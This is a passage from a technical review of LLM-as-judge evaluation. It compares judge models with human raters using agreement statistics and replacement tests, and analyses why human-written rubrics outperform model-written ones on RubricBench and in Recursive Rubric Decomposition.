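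These comparisons all use pairs of individual raters. When the researchers instead compared each judge with the average of the three people, its correlation on task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between people. Concluding that the judge agrees with people better than they agree with each other would repeat the mistake from the majority example, because the 0.474 comes from comparing individuals with each other, not with an average.

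The geometry in the title is another way of expressing correlation. Each rater's scores form a list of numbers, or a vector, and after subtracting the average score from each list, the angle between two vectors is

$$\theta = \arccos |r|$$

where $r$ is their correlation. An angle of 90° means the scores are unrelated, and a smaller angle means a closer match. To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one person and measured both that person and each judge against the average of the other two. On task quality the held-out person was at 56.4° and the judges averaged 60.7°, with the best judge at 55.3°. On linguistic acceptability the person was at 64.4°, the judges averaged 75.4°, and even the best was at 67.3°. Combining judges doesn't remove this gap, because averaging cancels their individual quirks and keeps the pattern they share.

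In the same study, LLM judges chose between health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Their average kappa was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. The second figure is low, but the dataset merges its annotators' labels into one reference, so there is no kappa between annotators to compare it with. The models may also be weaker in these languages than in English, where judges might agree with people more.

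A judge's agreement with itself is weak evidence that it agrees with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, use a rubric with five criteria to score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average score from nine people were 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate, and its scores were 23 points too high on average.

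The nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, which is very high for a 100-point scale, so disagreement among people can't explain the judges' failure. A tiny version of GPT-2 wrote the answers, and perhaps most were so obviously good or bad that people had little to disagree about. Tiwari's result is weak evidence about how current large judges compare with people, but any model can be consistent and still wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time.

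### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues turns the comparison with people into a yes-or-no decision. It takes at least three human annotators and a sample of perhaps 50 to 100 items, and tests whether the judge represents the group about as well as one of its members does. For preference pairs it works as follows:

1. Hold out one annotator. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the held-out person.
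2. Find $\rho^f$, the proportion of items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and $\rho^h$, the proportion on which the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Equal shares count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ lets the judge be a little worse, since it costs much less than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
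4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose there are three annotators and 100 pairs. The judge and the held-out person do equally well on 76 pairs, the judge does better on 11, and the person does better on 13. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.87 and $\rho^h$ is 0.89. The difference of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.05. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins easily because the difference is more than three standard errors below the limit. With an allowance of 0.1, it narrowly fails because the sample is too small to rule out a gap of that size. This failure doesn't show that the person is better.

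Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On MT-Bench, none won against any of the three experts, even with the larger allowance. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%, so comparing only those two figures would have suggested that GPT-4o was good enough. However, each item had only about two expert labels, which usually left a single person to compare with and made it hard for any judge to pass. On four other datasets, almost every model passed. The test also depends on the quality of the annotators, because if they are careless, a mediocre judge may represent the group as well as they do.

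The statistics also rely on each annotator labeling a reasonable number of items, which crowdsourced preference data often can't offer. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. The judge passes if

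$$R_m > R_h - 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

holds beyond reasonable doubt, where $R_h$ is the agreement of the all-human panels and $R_m$ that of the mixed ones. In other words, the judge may increase disagreement by at most a tenth.

On MultiPref, a set of preferences between chatbot answers, human agreement was only 0.28. Replacing one of the three human raters with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. Across 20 varied datasets, judges passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. Omar and colleagues checked the test on an image dataset with known correct labels. The test passed eight of the nine judge set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

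Passing the test is meaningless when human agreement is very low. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below 0.2. These datasets probably need better instructions or better annotators, because the current raters agree too little for any judge to reproduce a shared opinion.

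### Rubric scores and direct choices by the same experts

When people use rubrics, their scores may not match their own preferences. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 51 practicing lawyers. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer to each of 30 legal tasks. For each task, a lawyer either scored the three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs. The researchers then checked how well the scores and comparisons reproduced the intended order of quality.

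The lawyers' direct choices favored the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for their rubric scores, counting equal scores as half. Pooling the verdicts of all the lawyers on each task, about 17 for each method, gave an average rank correlation with the intended order of 0.908 for direct choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. Pooling helps direct choices because individual errors cancel out. It did little for rubric scores, where answers from two different levels earned the same points for a criterion about three quarters of the time. Scoring an answer with the rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 for a direct choice.

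But the lawyers may have been responding largely to length, since the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to make them longer than the excellent ones and had lawyers judge 300 pairs again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, then

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

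where $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ the effect of everything else. This gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for the rest, so with length balanced, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time. That isn't far above the rubric's 54.2%, although the two figures come from different samples and length may have helped the rubric scores as well. Longer legal answers can also be better ones, because they cover more exceptions and risks.

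A lawyer's direct choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, though they usually saw different versions of the answers. For rubric scores, the reliability between lawyers was 0.442. So neither method gives a very consistent standard for evaluating an LLM judge. GPT-5.4 also judged the answers both ways. The average correlation between its ordering of the three levels and the lawyers' ordering was 0.200 when both used the rubric and 0.375 when both chose directly. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the correlations were 0.242 and 0.611.

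With these rubrics, a judge that copied the lawyers' rubric scores perfectly would still often disagree with their direct choices. Anyone validating a rubric judge therefore has to decide whether it should reproduce the scores or the choices. The preference benchmarks test agreement with direct choices, while checking each criterion against expert labels tests agreement with rubric scores. Different rubrics might bring the lawyers' scores and choices closer together.

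### The missing baselines

Nobody seems to have published a human baseline for RewardBench 2, JudgeBench or PPE.

The lack of agreement data matters most for PPE's preference part, the only direct record of users' choices. It has one vote per pair, so nobody can use it to calculate agreement between people or to run either replacement test. A Skywork reward model reached 70.6%, which suggests that the ceiling is at least about that high, but it could be 75% or 90%. Having one more person judge each of 400 pairs would cost little and would estimate agreement to within about four or five points. But that person wouldn't know what the original user wanted, so the estimate would show how well a stranger can predict the user's choice, which is also what the judge has to do.

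To interpret a judge's score on JudgeBench, we would need to know how often people pick the correct answer. Without that figure, a score of 75% could be far above what ordinary raters achieve or well below what specialists achieve with enough time. Malik and colleagues' manual checks of RewardBench 2 don't give a human score either, because checking a proposed label is easier than choosing among four unmarked answers.

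*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a check in which three annotators, all senior doctoral students in language processing, judged 50 items from the original RewardBench that the study's ten best models most often got wrong. Agreement was 98% using the annotators' majority vote. Items that reward models often get wrong can therefore be easy for a small panel of specialists. If the same is true of RewardBench 2, a judge that scores 75% there has nearly 25 points to gain before it matches such a panel. On PPE's votes, however, a judge with the same score might already agree with users as often as another person would.

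## Human-written and model-written criteria compared

Of the four benchmarks, only RubricBench has a human-written rubric for every pair. Researchers can therefore test a judge on the same pairs with human-written and model-written criteria and compare its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did this with seven judge models, and each was at least 22 points more accurate with the human rubrics than with rubrics it wrote itself.

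### The pairs and their rubrics

The 1,147 pairs come from the existing benchmarks HelpSteer3 (human annotators' preferences between chatbot answers), PPE and RewardBench 2. Over a third are general chat. Coding and STEM questions make up a little under a quarter each, roughly a tenth of the pairs test instruction following, and 7% concern safety.

Many pairs in the source benchmarks are easy, so Zhang and colleagues kept only those that met at least one of three conditions:

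- The prompt has several distinct requirements, stated or implied.
- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.
- The pair produces faulty reasoning. Several judge models wrote out evaluations, and the researchers looked for at least two kinds of error, such as an invented step or a forgotten constraint.

Nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral students, wrote the rubrics. Two people independently drafted each rubric from the prompt, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping the criteria they agreed on and removing subjective or inessential ones. Most final rubrics had four to six criteria. The team also tested rubrics on answers from other models to check that the criteria separated good answers from bad ones. Three people therefore worked on each human rubric, whereas a model usually gets one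 attempt.

### Three conditions

Each judge compared the pairs of answers under three conditions. As a plain judge, it chose the better answer without a rubric. In the second condition, it wrote its own rubric from the prompt, without seeing the answers, and then applied it. In the third, it applied the human-written rubric. The instructions for applying a rubric were the same in both cases. They told the judge to decide whether each answer met each criterion, one criterion at a time, and then to choose the better answer based on those decisions, without using a formula to add up points.

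The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the rubric gap, the gain from replacing self-generated rubrics with human ones.

| Judge | Human-written | Self-generated | No rubric | Rubric gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 56.4 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 38.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 52.0 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 24.9 |
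| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 40.2 | 26.7 |

With this many pairs, the standard error of each gap is about two points, so the gaps are all too large to be due to chance. They are similar for weak and strong judges. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model here, is 13 points more accurate with human rubrics than Gemini-3-Pro is with its own. Self-generated rubrics add only 1.6 to 4.4 points for five of the seven judges, but 6.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 19 for DeepSeek.

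The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of prompt, as Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy shows.

| Domain | Self-generated | Human-written | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 74.2 | 85.5 | 11.3 |
| STEM | 65.2 | 84.4 | 19.2 |
| Chat | 54.4 | 82.1 | 27.7 |
| Coding | 59.0 | 88.2 | 29.2 |
| Safety | 25.3 | 91.3 | 66.0 |

The gap between human-written and model-written criteria is smallest for instruction following, where the prompt usually states its requirements and the model only has to copy them. The gap is very large for safety, but there are only about 80 safety pairs, and excluding them reduces the overall gap from 27 points to just 24.

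Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could do better with the model's criteria. Two people experienced in evaluating language models judged 100 of the pairs, chosen at random, using both kinds of rubric.

| Who judged | Human-written rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People's scores fell 31 points when they switched from human-written rubrics to Gemini's, and Gemini's scores fell 29. This is good evidence that the criteria are at fault, not just the judge's ability to apply them. However, nobody judged these pairs without a rubric. If people would have scored 90% without one, the human-written rubrics barely helped them, and the result mainly shows that following a bad rubric can make people judge worse than they would on their own.

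### Sampling, refining and adding criteria

Zhang and colleagues found that neither sampling more rubrics from a model nor having it revise its rubric helped. When they increased the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed around 57%. Over successive rounds of revision, Gemini-3-Flash went from 58.0% to 58.6% and back to 58.2%, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 46.7% to 45.7%. More samples can help only if some of them include the missing criterion, and a model that overlooks a requirement once may well overlook it every time.

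By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight. GPT-4o-mini rose from 64.5% to 72.7%. Excessive length alone can't explain why the model-written rubrics failed, since one method that wrote about four criteria per prompt still scored just 56.6% with Gemini-3-Flash.

The result for two criteria also gives a rough idea of how many criteria in a rubric matter. Suppose a rubric has five criteria, and Gemini reaches its full 85.3% accuracy if the sample includes at least one decisive criterion and its plain 56.4% otherwise. If only one of the five is decisive, two random criteria include it 40% of the time, and the expected accuracy is 68%. If two are decisive, the sample includes at least one of them 70% of the time, and the expected accuracy is about 77%. The measured 75.4% is closer to 77%, so a typical human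 rubric probably has more than one criterion that can settle the pair.

More elaborate methods have since reached the same limit. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of generating rubrics, including their own, which drafts five rubrics, keeps the best and revises it using example answers. On pairs where the two answers' scores clearly differed, accuracy ranged from 52.4% to 59.8%. They attribute these low figures to the deliberately difficult pairs in RubricBench, but that can't be the whole explanation, because six of the seven judges in the three-condition table scored above 80% on the full set with human rubrics.

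### What model-written rubrics leave out

Zhang and colleagues had a language model match each generated criterion against the human ones to find out what the models' rubrics lacked. The matching was strict, so "Is the explanation detailed?" did not match a criterion that required a particular concept. The table lists five published methods for writing rubrics and the accuracy of the judges that used each one.

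| Method | Criteria per rubric | Human criteria recovered | Criteria matching none | Accuracy, Gemini-3-Flash | Accuracy, DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% | – | 53.8% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% | 56.8% | – |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% | 56.6% | – |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% | – | 50.4% |

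CheckEval, the best method, still misses nearly half of the human criteria, even though it starts from broad criteria that people chose.

The share of model-written criteria that match no human criterion is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues call it the hallucination rate, but a short human rubric can leave out sensible criteria. If a model writes 15 criteria, people write five, and each human criterion matches a different one of the model's, then ten of the 15, or 67%, match nothing. OpenRubric's 73% isn't far above that. TICK's 74% is much worse, because its rubrics have only about six criteria.

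Both measures also lack a human baseline. Two annotators drafted every rubric, so Zhang and colleagues could have calculated how many of one annotator's criteria the other also wrote, but they don't report this. If the figure were 60%, CheckEval's 54% would look respectable. The matching is also imperfect, since the language model agreed with human experts on 79% of 200 sampled criteria.

Recovering more human criteria doesn't reliably make the judge more accurate. With DeepSeek as the judge, OpenRubric beats CheckEval by four points although it recovers fewer human criteria. With Gemini, Auto-Rubric and RocketEval are almost level, although far more of Auto-Rubric's criteria match no human criterion. The rubric generator in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) came closer to the human criteria than two competing generators did, yet its accuracy on RubricBench's chat pairs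 was only 52.7%. Accuracy probably depends on whether a rubric includes the few criteria that separate the two answers, which an average over all the criteria barely measures.

Ratings of individual criteria support the same conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, from 1 to 5. Human-written criteria averaged 3.83 and model-written ones 3.68. The models wrote more irrelevant criteria (17.9% got the lowest rating, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones) and more that were very rigid about wording or format, but these differences are small compared with the 27-point gap. The ratings cover only the criteria that were included, so they don't account for missing ones.

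In one RubricBench example, a single missing criterion reverses the verdict. A user asks for Java code to convert SQL queries to queries for MongoDB, a database that uses a different query language, and wants it to "handle all the cases". That isn't realistic, because many SQL queries have no simple equivalent in MongoDB. The human rubric has three requirements:

1. The answer acknowledges that covering every case is unrealistic.
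2. It defines which queries it supports and which it excludes.
3. It implements the conversion for the supported queries.

In the model's rubric, "all the cases" is a requirement. The rubric also requires a particular parsing library and design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned.

Answer A is a partial converter presented as complete. Answer B explains that full coverage isn't feasible and offers code for a limited set of queries. B wins easily under the human-written rubric because it is honest about its scope. Under the model-written rubric, B fails for being incomplete and A passes. A judge could therefore apply the model-written rubric correctly and still choose the wrong answer.

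This example is less clear-cut than it appears. Zhang and colleagues return to the same request when they discuss how judges misapply correct human rubrics. In that discussion, A doesn't compile, while B compiles but has comments where the conversion code should be. They criticize a judge that chose B on the grounds that it compiles. They may be describing a different pair of answers. If it is the same pair, neither answer is good, and the label depends on how much honesty about the scope should count.

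Researchers have found similar omissions in other fields. On health and research questions, *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models capture the general intent of human rubrics but miss their detailed criteria, including the clinical ones. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), writing a short rubric before comparing legal answers didn't consistently make models more accurate. The paper suggests that the models' criteria are too generic, whereas human legal rubrics are specific to the task.

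### The instructions for writing a rubric

The prompt that asks for the rubric may be partly to blame. The accuracies in the three-condition table match those of the OpenRubric method, whose prompt describes the model as a specialist in instruction following and asks for a checklist to judge whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives". A model that takes this literally will turn "all the cases" into a requirement. If the request is harmful, it will list the harmful details the user wanted.

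Zhang and colleagues see the poor safety results as a sign that models often lack the awareness to propose a refusal. But Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, used a different prompt that asks the model to consider what a strong answer needs and how answers are likely to fail. With this prompt and its own rubrics, Gemini-3-Flash got 50.0% of the safety pairs right, up from 25.3% with the original prompt. That is still no better than guessing, but it suggests that the original prompt caused a good part of the failure. Across all domains, the new prompt raised accuracy only slightly, from 58.0% to 60.1%.

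### Plain judges that score below chance

Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing all its verdicts would have given 59.8%, higher than either it or DeepSeek scored with their own rubrics. A judge does this much worse than chance only if something misleads it, and the pairs were selected to be misleading.

Such a filter can lower a judge's measured accuracy without any change in the judge. Suppose a judge is right on 700 of 1,000 ordinary pairs, and the filter keeps 30% of the pairs the judge gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. That leaves 210 right and 240 wrong, so accuracy falls from 70% to 47%. RubricBench's filter could have this effect even if it didn't use any judge's verdicts. Choosing pairs in which the worse answer is longer lowers the accuracy of every judge that favors length, and choosing pairs that cause faulty reasoning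 lowers the accuracy of judges that reason in similar ways.

Selection doesn't explain everything, however, because Sun and colleagues got quite different results on the same pairs.

| Judge | No rubric, Zhang and colleagues | No rubric, Sun and colleagues | Self-generated, Zhang and colleagues | Self-generated, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 56.1 | 46.7 | 51.8 |
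| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 57.9 | 58.0 | 60.1 |

The 16-point difference for GPT-4o-mini without a rubric is far too large to be chance, so it must come from how the researchers ran the judge. The judge may have reasoned before answering in one study but not in the other. Zhang and colleagues write that the plain judge gave its verdict without explicit reasoning, but the prompt they print asks for reasoning first, in nearly the same words as the prompt Sun and colleagues used. If Zhang and colleagues' plain judges did answer immediately, some of the gain they attribute to self-generated rubrics may have come from letting the judge write out its reasoning.

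The new figures undermine the claim that a self-generated rubric is better than none. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 6.5 points becomes a loss of 4.3. Across the five judges that Sun and colleagues tested this way, accuracy averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with a self-generated one. Some judges improved and others got worse, with Qwen3.5-397B falling from 63.7% to 57.6%.

The rubric gap is much better supported. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, Sun and colleagues measured 83.1% with the human rubrics, a gap of 24.1 points. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 83.4% over six runs with the same model and rubrics. Two other methods of applying the human rubrics scored only 69% and 70% in that paper's tests, mainly because about a fifth of the pairs ended in ties, which counted as errors.

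Human rubrics do far better than self-generated ones on these pairs, but the gap could be much smaller on ordinary pairs. The filter favors prompts with several requirements, where a checklist should help most, and answers whose length or polish misleads a judge without a checklist. Measuring the gap on typical chatbot conversations would require writing rubrics for an unfiltered sample. The gap also doesn't prove that people have to write the criteria, since a set that Sun and colleagues learned from preference data reached 82.8%.

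### Whose judgments the labels record

Only some of the labels that Zhang and colleagues call human preferences record what a person preferred. The researchers seem to have kept these labels from the source benchmarks, and the quality checks they describe are for the rubrics.

The categories in Sun and colleagues' breakdown of the results suggest what the mixture contains. "Human-preference" is the name of PPE's set of user votes. MBPP, GPQA and IFEval belong to PPE's correctness part, and "precise IF" is a RewardBench 2 domain. "Helpful" and "harmlessness" don't correspond to any of the three named sources, so there may be a fourth. High accuracy on RubricBench therefore means agreement with a mixture of annotators, users, answer keys and safety policies.

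Where the label records correctness, the rubric writer and the labeler don't need to share any tastes. But a human rubric could also help by giving the judge the answer. An annotator who solves a physics problem may write the answer into a criterion. The rules would allow this because the answer follows from the prompt alone, but the criterion then gives the judge knowledge as well as a standard. The published examples don't include such a criterion. If such criteria are common in the STEM and coding rubrics, part of the gap there reflects the annotators' ability to solve the problems.

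Safety judgments, as in RewardBench 2, depend on policy rather than on what the user wanted. In one example, a user requests a detailed, gruesome description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human rubric requires a refusal, which nearly determines which answer wins, and the label favors the answer that refuses. The 91% accuracy on these pairs shows that the annotators and the labels mostly follow the same policy.

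For everyday requests, agreement between the annotators and the labels is less certain. Another user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate instead of guessing it, which matches the label. The model's rubric rewards the answer that assumes 3% and calculates the savings. Plenty of users might prefer that answer, at least if it stated the assumption clearly, because they would get a rough figure immediately and could correct the rate later.

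Sun and colleagues examined the 194 pairs where human rubrics led GPT-OSS-120B to the wrong answer. In one, the rubric for a light-novel scene gave too much weight to whether the answer named a specific breakfast item. In another, the user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness, so the judge chose a long reply with topics nobody had asked for over the short one labeled as better. Sun and colleagues' learned criteria also failed on 42 of these pairs. The researchers attributed 18 of those failures to personal taste that no checkable criterion could capture, 19 to the judge's limited ability, and five to labels that were probably wrong.

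People using the human rubrics reached 92% accuracy, which suggests that such conflicts are fairly rare overall. They may be much more common among the user votes, where each label records one person's taste. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report the rubric gap for those votes alone, though that figure would best show whether human-written criteria bring a judge closer to ordinary users.

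## Generating criteria without preference labels

Very few prompts come with a human-written rubric, so a judge must usually use model-written criteria. Several methods have a model write these criteria without access to preference labels, which record which answers people preferred. The simplest is to show the model the prompt and ask for a rubric.

### Rubrics written from the prompt alone

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B write rubrics and judge answers with them. They tested both models on the 350 JudgeBench pairs made from GPT-4o's answers and on about 10,200 of PPE's user votes. The judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the answer with the higher total won. The table gives accuracy in percent.

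| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE votes | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain judge) | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| From the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's score by 12.7 points on JudgeBench and 11.9 on the votes, and lowered Llama's scores by about as much. For the last row, the model writing the rubric also received eight sample answers to the prompt, separate from the pair it later judged. GPT-4o then scored 11 points above its plain score on JudgeBench but 2.4 points below it on the votes. Llama only returned to roughly its plain score.

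Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. Their prompt for checking criteria probably made this worse. It includes one answer and one criterion but not the user's question, and it tells the judge not to use outside knowledge. Under these restrictions, a judge can check whether an answer names a particular conclusion, but not whether it "reaches the correct conclusion".

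GPT-4o scored 42.9%, but a judge with useless criteria would still be right about half the time, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Either the criteria favored the wrong answers, or many pairs ended in ties that counted as errors. The paper doesn't give a tie rate, but if a quarter of the pairs tied, breaking ties by coin toss would raise GPT-4o's expected scores to 55.4% on JudgeBench and 67.7% on the votes, almost exactly the plain judge's scores.

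A tie rate of that size is plausible for a short rubric with equal weights. If two answers differ on each criterion 30% of the time, and each answer is equally likely to be the one that meets it, a rubric with seven criteria ties on 28% of pairs and one with 20 criteria ties on 16%. *RubricRAG* reports many ties with coarse criteria, because good and bad answers both met them.

On RubricBench, where the judge had to choose A or B, Sun and colleagues found that prompt-only rubrics left average accuracy about the same, while Zhang and colleagues found that these rubrics raised it. Much of the loss on JudgeBench and PPE may therefore come from adding up verdicts without a way to break ties.

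Accuracy also depends on which model writes the rubric. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had several models write rubrics from the prompt alone and always used GPT-4.1-mini to check the criteria. With half credit for ties, accuracy on all 620 JudgeBench pairs was 60.9% with GPT-4.1's rubrics, 71.2% with Qwen3.5-397B's and 78.7% with GLM-5.1's. Since the checking model was the same, the 18-point range comes from the rubrics. A likely reason is that stronger models work out the solution while writing the rubric and include it in the criteria.

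### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen and colleagues propose a remedy called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). It starts from a rubric written with sample answers and keeps making the criteria narrower:

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four answers to the prompt. The rubric writer sees all eight and drafts a rubric, which on JudgeBench has 7.4 criteria on average.
2. A model checks every criterion against the eight answers. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the writer proposes two narrower ones.
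3. A filter compares answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o, with answers from a weaker one, Llama-3-8B. It discards any criterion that favors the weaker model's answers.
4. A second filter discards a new criterion if existing ones already cover at least 70% of its meaning, or if it contradicts one of them.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals.

On JudgeBench, the rubrics level off at about 20 criteria by the third round. The best version of RRD then gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to be correlated.

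The splitting step makes sense because a criterion that both answers meet can't affect which one wins. In a published example, the question is whether a student's reputation for dishonesty is admissible in a lawsuit for malicious prosecution. In the first draft of the rubric, the criterion is that the answer correctly considers the legal elements of the claim. The final rubric lists all four elements: someone started criminal proceedings, they ended in the accused's favor, there was no probable cause, and there was malice. A vague answer might pass the original criterion but would fail the narrower one.

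With RRD, GPT-4o reached 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on the PPE votes, while Llama reached 64.8% and 70.9%. All four scores are well above the plain judge's. GPT-4o's 73.7% is also higher than the Skywork reward model's 70.6%, and it means the highest possible agreement with these votes must be at least about 74%.

Comparing equal-weight RRD with the simpler rubrics written from sample answers shows how much splitting and filtering add. GPT-4o gained 3.2 points on JudgeBench and 6.5 on the votes. Only the JudgeBench gain could be due to chance, since that benchmark has just 350 pairs. The stopping rule may have slightly inflated the JudgeBench scores, because the researchers tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 rejected proposals on JudgeBench itself, and 15 gave the best result. With the best weights, however, the scores under the four limits differed by less than two points.

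The stronger-and-weaker filter makes the risky assumption that the stronger model's answers are better in whatever respect the criterion describes. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and they recommend turning the filter off in such areas. For example, if a user asks for a reply under 100 words and the stronger model tends to write more, the weaker model's answers will meet the limit more often, and the filter will remove the length criterion.

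One of the paper's own examples ends up much like this. A user wants a sales email for a website-speed service, as short as possible. The first draft of the rubric limits the email to 100 words. The final rubric has 30 criteria but no word limit, and the paper doesn't show which step removed it. One criterion still concerns brevity. Two others separately reward a mention of search rankings, and the rest ask for such things as an analogy, case studies, dollar figures and a description of the technical tools, so no short email could meet all 30.

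A rubric like this favors long answers, as PPE's voters often do, so some of RRD's gain on the votes may come from length. RRD's accuracy on pairs where the user chose the shorter answer would help determine whether it does, but Shen and colleagues don't report it.

Yang and colleagues reran RRD with equal weights, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write the rubrics. RRD raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 67.3% with prompt-only rubrics to 73.3%, recalculated from their scores by subject. But it lowered accuracy on the chat pairs of RM-Bench, another preference benchmark, from 63.0% to 58.8%, and on its safety pairs from 86.1% to 76.4%. Across nine test sets, RRD and prompt-only rubrics scored almost the same, at 71.6% and 71.1%. The drop on safety pairs is consistent with the filter removing criteria that reward refusals, but the rerun didn't test the filter separately.

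### Better criteria or borrowed answers

JudgeBench mostly tests whether a judge can find the solution, and the plain judge had to do so unaided. RRD's rubric writer was given eight attempts, four of them by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than GPT-4o. The rubric writer could have copied Gemini's solutions into the criteria, so the judge may have improved because it was given the answer.

The instructions for writing the rubrics contradict themselves on whether a criterion may state the answer. They forbid criteria that answer the question directly, but they also require each criterion to contain everything needed to check it, and they give "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as a good example.

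Some of the published rubrics contain solutions. In one prompt, there are 10 apples today, someone ate one yesterday, and the question is how many are left. The first criterion requires the answer to state that 10 remain. For the multiple-choice legal question, one of the final criteria includes the rule that character evidence is admissible when character is directly at issue, which closely matches one of the ten options.

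Shen and colleagues also varied which models wrote the sample answers, but always used GPT-4o to write the rubrics. The table gives accuracy on JudgeBench in percent.

| Source of the sample answers | RRD, equal weights | RRD, best weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o only | 57.4 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 60.3 |

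RRD improves on the plain judge by 17.7 points, and 11 of those points disappear without Gemini's answers. With equal weights and only its own answers to learn from, GPT-4o is barely better than with no rubric. Shen and colleagues suggest that another model's answers help because they show the rubric writer a different style of reasoning. However, Gemini's answers alone do nearly as well as the mixture, and adding Llama's answers to GPT-4o's increases variety without improving results. The quality of the sample answers seems to matter much more than their variety.

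The results for Llama-3.1-405B suggest that borrowed answers don't explain all of the improvement. Llama was also given Gemini's answers, but it scored 56.0% with the rubrics it wrote from them, below its baseline of 57.4%. Its score improved only after RRD split and filtered the criteria. Copying could still explain that gain, because RRD provides sample answers again each time it splits a criterion, which gives Llama more chances to copy a solution. Llama may also be worse than GPT-4o at recognizing which of eight conflicting answers is right.

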